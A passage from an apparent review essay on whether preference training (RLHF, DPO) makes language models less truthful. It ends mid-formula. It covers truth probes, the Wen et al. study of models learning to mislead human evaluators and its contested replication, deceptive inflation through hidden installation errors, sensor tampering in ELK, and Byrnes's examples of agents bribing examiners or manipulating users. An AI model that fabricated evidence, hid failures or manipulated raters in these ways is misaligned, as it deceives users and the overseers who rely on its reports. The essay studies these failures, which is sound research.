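r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / standard deviation of p × √(q × (1 − q))

and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, while an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them at all.

Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements and claims that only the first two are true. Its average belief is 0.85 for the statements it affirms and 0.15 for those it denies, a difference of 0.70. The standard deviation of the four beliefs is 0.354, and q is 0.5. So r = (0.70 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is about 0.01.

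If the model also claims that the third statement is true, its average belief in the statements it affirms falls to 0.633, while its belief in the one it denies is 0.1. Now q is 0.75, so r = 0.533 / 0.354 × 0.433, or about 0.65, and the index rises to 0.35. The table shows other patterns of claims with the same four beliefs.

| Statements claimed to be true, by belief | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
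| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

A model that systematically claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same index as an honest model. Liang and colleagues recognise this and use the sign of r to tell them apart. The third row shows a less obvious problem. A model that denies something it is 80% sure of gets the same index as one that affirms something it is 80% sure is false, although the first model's excessive caution might serve a customer much better. The shop training also pushed the assistant towards claiming that everything is true, but a model that does this has no index, because it makes no denials to compare with its affirmations.

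In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. This large increase is consistent with the rise in positive claims where belief was low. The setting is fairly simple, however, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

The indices they also report for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987) on their new scenarios are weak evidence that these models are almost totally indifferent to truth. For this test, they kept only scenarios in which the assistant knew of a drawback and recorded whether it disclosed it. If a model correctly believes that nearly all the drawbacks exist, its beliefs hardly vary, so they can't explain much of the variation in what it discloses. For an ideal assistant that disclosed every drawback, the index would be undefined, because its disclosures wouldn't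 vary at all. The correlations published with these scores also seem to be ten times too large. The −0.48 listed for GPT-4o-mini would give an index of 0.52, while −0.048 gives the published 0.952. The test also didn't include versions of the models from before preference training, so it couldn't measure the effect of that training.

### Truth probes before and after post-training

If training makes a model's statements less truthful without removing its knowledge, its internal representation of truth should survive. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and a similarly sized Mistral model. They compared each base model with its finished "instruct" version and with a version that others had fine-tuned only on example answers.

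Du and colleagues used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and asked the models to label each one as true or false after four worked examples. They calculated a truth direction separately for the base and post-trained versions of each model, and the two directions were very similar. They then tested whether a probe built from the base model could identify true statements from the activations of the post-trained version. For each topic in the table, they built the probe from the other five topics. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

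| Topic | Base model, own probe | Finished model, own probe | Finished model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Inventors | 93% | 89% | 92% |
| Animal classes | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Chemical element symbols | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| General facts | 77% | 82% | 81% |

A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the finished model as a probe trained on the finished model itself. If post-training had replaced the model's representation of truth with a representation of what people like, the base model's probe should have done much worse.

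A probe might detect something that has no effect on the model's answer, so Du and colleagues also changed the activations directly. Adding the truth direction to a false statement's activations pushed the model towards labelling it "true", and subtracting it from a true statement's activations did the reverse. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the effect ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across topics with the finished model's own direction, and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. The direction therefore influences the answer, at least when the model labels statements as true or false.

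Du and colleagues also looked at where the model stores facts. They ran it on a false statement, such as one that puts Seattle in France, and replaced one part of its activations with the matching part from a true statement. If this pushed the answer towards "true", that part probably carried the relevant knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. Activations from the base model usually worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training adds new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable.

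The similarity of the truth directions doesn't just reflect an insensitive test, because the same methods did detect a change in the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. That direction differed sharply between base and post-trained models, and the base model's version had little effect on the post-trained model.

These results make it less likely that post-training damages a model's grasp of simple facts, but they don't isolate preference training. The finished Llama model went through Meta's whole post-training process. The version fine-tuned on examples came from a different developer, so it isn't the model Meta's preference training started from. The statements were also easy and uncontroversial, and raters would have had little reason to prefer a falsehood about which country a city is in.

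Du and colleagues' findings are consistent with the claim that a model still represents what is true after preference training, but they come from different models doing a different task. A stronger test, which neither study ran, would apply probes to the same model just before and just after preference training, using cases where it makes false claims that its judges like.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

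Preference training could also make a model better at arguing for answers that happen to be wrong, which would mislead people even if the model believes what it says. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under a standard RLHF process, although nobody intends it.

Wen and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In one, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known answers, so they could compare people's judgements with the truth. They used models with about seven billion parameters, based on Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs.

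Wen and colleagues used different reward models in two separate versions of the passages task. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the passage answers and ten students to judge the programs. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read.

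| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The paper's best-known results are in the last column, where the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for passages and 18.3 for programs. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

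The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on passage answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence. In one answer about open-access publishing, it invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs were harder to read but better at passing simple tests. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

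The earlier calculations treated d as fixed, but here training seems to have lowered it. With the task-specific reward, the share of judgements that did not accept a wrong answer fell from 59% to 35%. If the same happens in ordinary preference training, those calculations are too optimistic, and a developer who collects new preference data from the trained model will be asking raters to catch errors they are more likely to miss.

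Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). In the passages task, the training program cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

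The reward model was given even less information. It had the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it had no reliable way to reward correct answers and could only score whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF. Always picking the same letter gives the right answer about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, which would explain why accuracy stayed near 50%.

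Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 to fit the longer text. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and instructed the reward model to discount quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

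To find out what had made the difference, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the problems with missing text but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly mattered for learning to answer correctly. But "reward hacking", defined here as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Changing the model or the prompts may therefore have been enough to remove it, and they did not test these changes separately. Their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking is stronger than this result supports.

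Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern. It would not count a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at 50%, yet such a model could mislead more people than before. Only a study with human evaluators could detect that, and their study did not repeat the human part of the experiment.

They also reran only one of the three settings. The 24.1-point rise came from the task-specific reward model, which they did not retest, although it never saw the stories either. The programming result has had even less scrutiny. The code for that experiment cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

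The original team replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. Real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes, so the team imitated that weakness by giving the reward model limited information. It added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that it never prompted or fine-tuned a model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded one for doing so. On this view, the deception was still unintended, because the models learned from a flawed reward and then misled human evaluators who had taken no part in the training.

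This is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it doesn't support the claim about standard practice. Even a hurried rater can look up a passage to check a quotation, but this reward model was given no passage. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The paper presented its training as a standard process and mentioned neither restriction, so readers could not tell how unusual the conditions were.

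The human results still hold for these particular models. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them and a financial reason to be right accepted more wrong answers from the models after training. Chandna and colleagues also agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. We do not yet know how large the effect is when both the model and the reward model have the information they need.

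The missing text also affects what we can infer from the experiment about belief. A model that has seen a tenth of a story usually can't tell which answer is right, so it is not hiding the right answer when it argues for the wrong one. This may also help explain why a probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, even though it had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. They took this result as a warning that unintended deception is harder to detect, but a probe for known falsehoods should fail if the model doesn't know that its answer is false.

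## Judging the argument that human approval cannot stand in for the world

Many of the faults described so far look fixable. A developer could give raters more time, give the reward model the whole passage, or stop training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a deeper problem would remain even if every rater were careful and expert, because people judge an answer before anyone knows what its effects will be.

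### Judging a cake before anyone eats it

Suppose a model writes a cake recipe. A baker can read it and predict whether the cake will be good, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement". Or someone can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. This report is a grounded reward because it measures what happened after the model acted. Both signals are people's opinions, but they differ in when people give them. Silver and Sutton also count reports of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache as grounded rewards, along with measurements such as heart rate and exam results.

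Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Raters judge an answer before they can see its consequences.
2. Their choices therefore reflect what they expect to happen, which may differ from what does happen.
3. Training favours the answers that raters like, so it passes over answers that are better than raters realise.
4. A model trained this way can't become better than its raters can appreciate.

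In an invented example, 80% of bakers would choose an ordinary recipe over one with an odd ingredient, but 80% of people who taste both cakes prefer the odd one. If the model starts out equally likely to write either recipe, training on the bakers' choices with an optimisation pressure of β = 3 lowers the probability of the odd recipe to under 2%, while training on the tasters' choices at the same pressure raises it to over 98%. Silver and Sutton call the limit that results from prejudgement an "impenetrable ceiling", although they write only that prejudgement "usually" leads to one.

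The point about timing applies more to recommendations than to facts. Nobody can be sure how a new cake will taste until someone bakes it, but the Great Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon, and a rater can look this up before choosing an answer. For factual claims, whether raters can see and understand the evidence matters more than when they judge.

### Sutton's wider claim about ground truth

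In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton makes the broader claim that large language models have no ground truth at all. His argument is about imitating text rather than human approval, so it would apply even to a base model that no rater has ever scored. Such a model learns what a person would say in a given situation. Sutton holds that real knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen, which can then be checked against what does happen. On this view, a model in conversation gets no such correction, because its training never defined a right thing to say.

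Patel objected that a language model does make predictions, since it predicts the next token and learns from its mistakes. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action and not the world's response to it.

The claim is hard to apply to preference training. Sutton says that in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever earns reward. RLHF does supply a reward, but Sutton also calls the reward function "arbitrary", since it might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. Having a goal therefore doesn't determine whether a model's answers are true. For example, a reward for repeating the Great Wall myth would provide ground truth in Sutton's sense while making the model less accurate.

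In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel concedes that predicting human text isn't learning from ground truth, but argues that it prepares a model to do so. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. Imitating people lets it succeed on some attempts, which reinforcement learning can then build on. Patel cites models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole working applications. Patel also sees imitation as continuous with reinforcement learning, because a model that predicts text is in effect rewarded after every token for how well it guessed.

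Sutton now seems closer to this view. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he sees no reason in principle why prior knowledge and learning should conflict, but says that in practice people attached to existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far language models can develop without learning continually, which has little bearing on whether raters' approval tracks the truth.

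### Raters who see only part of what happened

An early experiment shows that judging after the event isn't enough. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators were judging what the robot had done rather than a plan, but they saw it from a bad angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

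Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what such gaps do to training. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, guesses the rest, and judges the result by

apparent value = sum over possible explanations of (rater's belief in the explanation × its value if true)

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, but an empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried.

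As an invented example, suppose a success is worth 10, doing nothing 0, a visible failure −10, and a hidden failure −12, since the user won't know to fix it. Installations succeed 60% of the time. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.25 × (−12), or −3.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
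| Tries to install and shows errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3.0 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. Honesty would look better to the rater only if they were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. After training, they would be right to conclude this, because every empty log would mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would judge it correctly on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

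They call this behaviour deceptive inflation, where the assistant looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an advisor how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot that buries a simple correct answer under pages of supporting detail might be doing something similar.

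Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater isn't the best, it must involve at least one of these faults. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also covers direct preference optimisation. Even when raters have only a partial view, the behaviour that looks best to them may also be the best. Whether it is depends on what they can't see and what they assume about it.

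Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the missing information in four small simulations by building the rater's beliefs into the training. The assistant learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. If successful installations look the same to the rater with and without error suppression, the developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would mind the suppression. Where possible, developers can avoid this problem by showing the rater more of what happened, as OpenAI did with the white lines.

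### Reporting what is so or what a person would conclude

Raters could also ask the model about what they can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why its answers might not help. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would produce a reassuring picture only by tampering with the cameras, and the model would take the tampering into account when predicting the picture, even though the picture hides it.

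Suppose the cameras are guarding a diamond, and people train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The model could learn to report what it has inferred about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. As long as people label the training questions correctly, both methods score perfectly, so the training doesn't favour the honest one. The two methods give different answers only when someone fools the cameras.

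Predictable labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose doctored videos fool the labeller in 20 of 1,000 training cases. A model that predicts the labeller's conclusions matches all 1,000 labels, while one that reports the facts matches only 980, so training favours the first. Careless slips don't have this effect, because neither model can predict them.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the problem to chatbots. Training a chatbot on a list of correct answers rewards it equally for telling the truth and for saying what its questioner believes is true. In the Great Wall example, a questioner who knows the facts would get the same answer either way, and so could not tell which of the two the chatbot had learned. A questioner who believes the myth would get a different answer depending on which it had learned, but would mark the honest answer wrong.

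The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions. One type of proposal rewarded answers that were hard to predict or that varied with the model's internal state, on the theory that a model imitating a person would make less use of that state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The model could treat its internal state as a random number, use it to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary as required but be no more informed than the person's.

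The argument shows that correct labels can't guarantee honest reporting, but it doesn't show which method a model will learn in practice. Du and colleagues took truth probes from base models and applied them to finished ones, but they tested only uncontroversial facts, so their results don't answer that question either.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

There is better experimental evidence on what happens when training optimises too strongly for an imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored the language model's answers. The gold score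 first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at d = a / b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers gains one point. Choosing the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, and with 24 million answers the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

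More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues also calculate that developers should do better if they collect fresh comparisons during training, so that the reward model can learn about the new kinds of answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in direct methods, which train without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit their results when GPT-4 judged quality.

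Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, trace such failures to the assumption that a model is improving if its reward is rising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment responds to an agent's actions. RLHF replaces that environment with a reward model, which often matches at most 60% to 75% of held-out human choices.

But these experiments measure only how far a learned reward departs from the gold model's preferences, so they cannot show whether those preferences match the truth. If the gold model preferred the Great Wall myth and a smaller reward model learned this preference perfectly, the gold model's score would not decline, however often the trained model repeated the myth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

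A newer result describes a different limit, one that would hold even with flawless judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant and K isn't the limiting factor, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. A law of this form also closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons.

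This limit rises with more data, though very slowly, so it isn't the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe. It is a practical reason for developers to match optimisation pressure to the amount of data they have. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M, because a larger K risks over-optimising and a smaller one wastes information.

### How high the ceiling is

Silver and Sutton's ceiling depends on how much information about the world raters' judgements carry, and they can carry a great deal. A rater who marks down the Great Wall myth after reading an encyclopaedia is passing on measurements that somebody else made. A baker who has made hundreds of cakes bases predictions about a recipe on how those cakes turned out. Silver and Sutton write that prejudgements are not "directly" grounded in reality, which leaves room for indirect grounding of this kind.

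Their best reply concerns errors that everyone shares. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. Asking more experts of the time wouldn't have helped, since people overturned such ideas by running experiments and observing the results. Checking sources has the same limitation, because it corrects a rater's mistake only if the source's author got the facts right. But for most questions people ask a chatbot, someone has already established the facts, and a more common problem is that raters don't have time to look them up.

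An agent trained on human judgements can also exceed its raters' own ability. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one. In some Atari games, agents trained on human judgements reached superhuman performance, and human feedback sometimes worked better than the game's own score. OpenAI nevertheless warned that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks right. The evaluators also watched clips of the agents in action, so these successes don't show that people can judge an action as well before seeing it carried out.

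Mathematics gives a clearer example of what a model can do when its reward doesn't depend on raters. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which generated about 100 million proofs by working with a proof checker. The checker accepts any valid proof, however unpromising it looks to a mathematician, so no rater has to appreciate the idea in advance. This supports their view that models can go further when human prejudgement doesn't decide what counts as success.

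But AlphaProof didn't learn from the physical world. Sutton told Patel that "the math problems are different", because mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the empirical world has to be learned. AlphaProof also had to start with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians.

Experts might also be able to judge much of the work in such fields. Suppose a model proposes a fast algorithm for an unsolved problem. Experts who could not have found the algorithm themselves may still be able to follow the argument and confirm that it works. They would probably need far longer than the three minutes a crowdworker might have to compare a pair of answers.

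A computer can run a program and test whether the output is right, but a program can pass every test and still be badly organised. Success on the parts that tests cover is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and even weaker evidence about a biography or medical advice, where no program can check the whole answer. We also cannot infer from a finished model's achievements how good it would have been with preference training alone, because developers now combine that training with rewards for checked results.

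### Outcomes can mislead too

Rewarding outcomes instead of approval given before the event may still mean rewarding approval. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded rewards includes likes, visits, sales and profit, and several of these are forms of approval. By their standard, a thumbs-up from a user who has just read an answer seems to resemble a report from someone who has just eaten a cake. Yet such ratings seem to have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The person eating the cake knows best whether they enjoyed it, but a user may have no idea whether the answer they read is true. A grounded reward helps with truth only if the outcome depends on the truth and a person or instrument records that outcome correctly.

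Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents that learn from experience will probably become very powerful, but argues that grounded rewards don't make them do what people want. If the reward depends on the steps recorded by a fitness tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's Spanish exam result, an agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. These rewards come from events in the world, but they don't guarantee that the user gets fitter or learns Spanish. The cameras in Christiano and colleagues' example have the same weakness, since they can be tampered with.

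Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. In their proposal, a neural network combines signals from the world into a reward suited to the user's goal, and the combination then changes depending on how satisfied the user is. If relying on step counts led to bad advice, the user would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes replies that choosing flexibly among rewards doesn't help if an agent can exploit every one of them. He adds that an agent could also pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

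This criticism is most serious for agents much more capable than today's, as Byrnes acknowledges. For now, developers can usually notice a problem, change the reward and train again. But they can only correct problems that somebody notices. If users' satisfaction ultimately determines the reward, a false answer that nobody discovers will leave the reward unchanged, just as it would in ordinary preference training.

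People also have to decide which outcomes count. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* points out that people build even the environments for training on checkable tasks, and choose which skills to teach there. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Khurram Javed similarly complains that artificial training data depends on human experts to decide what is worth learning from. He wants agents to learn from their own experience instead, but somebody would still have to give them a goal. A model that recommends headache remedies, for example, could be rewarded for how little pain users report an hour later or for how few headaches they have over the next six months. Because taking some painkillers too often can cause headaches, the two rewards could favour opposite advice. Users' reports can show what each remedy did, but a person has to choose between quick relief and fewer headaches.

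## Choosing a correction: evidence, outcomes and automatic checks in place of approval

Developers can reduce the influence of approval without giving up preference training. They can show raters the sources, have a program choose the preferred answer, or correct the reward for a known bias. They can also delay rating until people know the outcome, or compute the reward by comparing the response with a known answer. The methods that rely least on approval work best on questions people have already answered, because they usually need established facts to check against.

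### Showing raters the sources

Raters miss errors largely because checking a claim takes much longer than reading it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model find the evidence, giving GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages. The model wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted, and raters saw those passages with the answer. A rater could then judge whether the passages supported an answer about the Great Wall, for example, without having to research the subject.

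The project collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time, even with the references removed. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 did worse on both measures, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from better-informed raters and how much from the search engine.

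Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tied claims more closely to their sources. Their model, GopherCite, supported each answer with a quotation, which the software required to match the retrieved page word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the answer they preferred. In the final evaluation, 80% of answers to factual questions were both plausible and supported, as were 67% of answers to questions that asked for an explanation.

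GopherCite could also decline to answer when its best attempt got a low score from the reward model. Declining about a third of the questions raised the two rates to 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. For every 100 factual questions, that means roughly 60 good answers and 7 poor ones instead of 80 and 20, so declining removed 20 good answers and 13 poor ones. The trade was better for explanations, where declining removed about 14 good answers and 20 poor ones.

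A supporting quotation can still be false. An old trivia book would support the myth about the Great Wall word for word. TruthfulQA includes a question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, and WebGPT's answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, and that citations make the remaining errors look more authoritative. One remedy they suggest is training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

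### Letting a fact check choose the answer

Checking sources by hand is also expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes over a single biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. They replaced the rater with a program but kept the rest of preference training. The program builds its pairs as follows:

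1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into short factual claims.
3. A smaller model, trained for fact-checking, decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim.
4. The share of supported claims becomes the answer's score.
5. For every two answers to the prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. The program discards ties.

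Suppose one answer about the Great Wall makes four claims: that it is in northern China, that several dynasties built it, that much of what survives is from the Ming dynasty, and that it is visible from the Moon. The first three have support, so the answer scores 75%. If a second answer makes five claims and three have support, it scores 60%, and the first becomes the chosen answer in the pair. Ten answers about each person give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without any human judgements.

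Tian and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation on these pairs. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for two versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. One had been fine-tuned only on example answers, and Meta had already trained the other, Llama 2 Chat, with RLHF.

| Starting model and task | Correct claims, before → after | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
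| Fine-tuned model, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, biographies | 19.0 → 19.9 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, medical questions | 9.6 → 9.4 | 5.5 → 5.3 |

The fine-tuned model's false claims fell by more than half on biographies and by just under half on medical questions. Its correct claims rose on both, so it wasn't simply saying less. The method helped Llama 2 Chat much less and barely improved its medical answers.

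A model might learn to score better on the fact-checking program without getting more facts right. To test this, the researchers gave people the Wikipedia articles and had them count errors in answers from the older Llama 1. By their count, training raised the accuracy of its biographies from 58% to 85%, so most of the improvement was real. However, GPT-4 judged the trained Llama 1 less conversational on 31 of 40 questions.

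The FLAME pilot study found the opposite when the preferred biographies came from a version of the model that could look things up. Here, by contrast, both answers in each pair came from a model that could not look things up, so training favoured facts it could already produce.

The program needs a reliable reference text, which rules out many obscure subjects, so Tian and colleagues also tried a version without one. It turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times, groups answers with the same meaning, and uses the share in the largest group as the score. On biographies, this version cut the fine-tuned model's false claims to 2.1, but it also reduced correct claims slightly, to 11.3. A false answer that the model gives consistently would score as highly as a true one.

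Ranking whole answers can also reinforce false claims. In the Great Wall example, the chosen answer contains the myth, so training makes the myth more likely along with the three true claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by scoring each sentence separately. The model learns only from the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false sentences in the rejected one.

A more recent method saves effort by checking less. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start with ordinary preference pairs and have GPT-4o-mini give each answer one label, factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, they swap the two. They also make training push harder on pairs that contrast a true answer with a false one, by changing the loss to

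loss = −log logistic((m − λ × Δh) / β)

Here m measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0, this is ordinary direct preference optimisation. If β is 10 and m has reached 20, the ordinary method treats the pair as nearly learned and trains on it at only 12% of full strength. With λ = 100, the value used in the main experiments, training on a pair with Δh = 1 continues at almost full strength until m approaches 100.

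For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with noticeable factual errors fell from 42% to 8%, compared with 30% after ordinary direct preference optimisation on the same data. Gemma-2-2B's error rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, but the ordinary method raised it to 14.2%. The ordinary method increased errors in five of the seven models tested. That result may exaggerate the harm of typical preference data, because Chaduvula and colleagues had added false answers written by a model and rebalanced the data.

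GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so any errors it tends to miss would go undetected at both stages. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide a more independent check. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on them rose from 50% to 58.5%, while the ordinary method lowered it to 47%. A single label also suits short answers better than long ones, because if an answer contains three true claims about the Great Wall and one myth, the label can't show which is which.

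### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward model's main fault is that it favours agreement, a developer could leave the preference data alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

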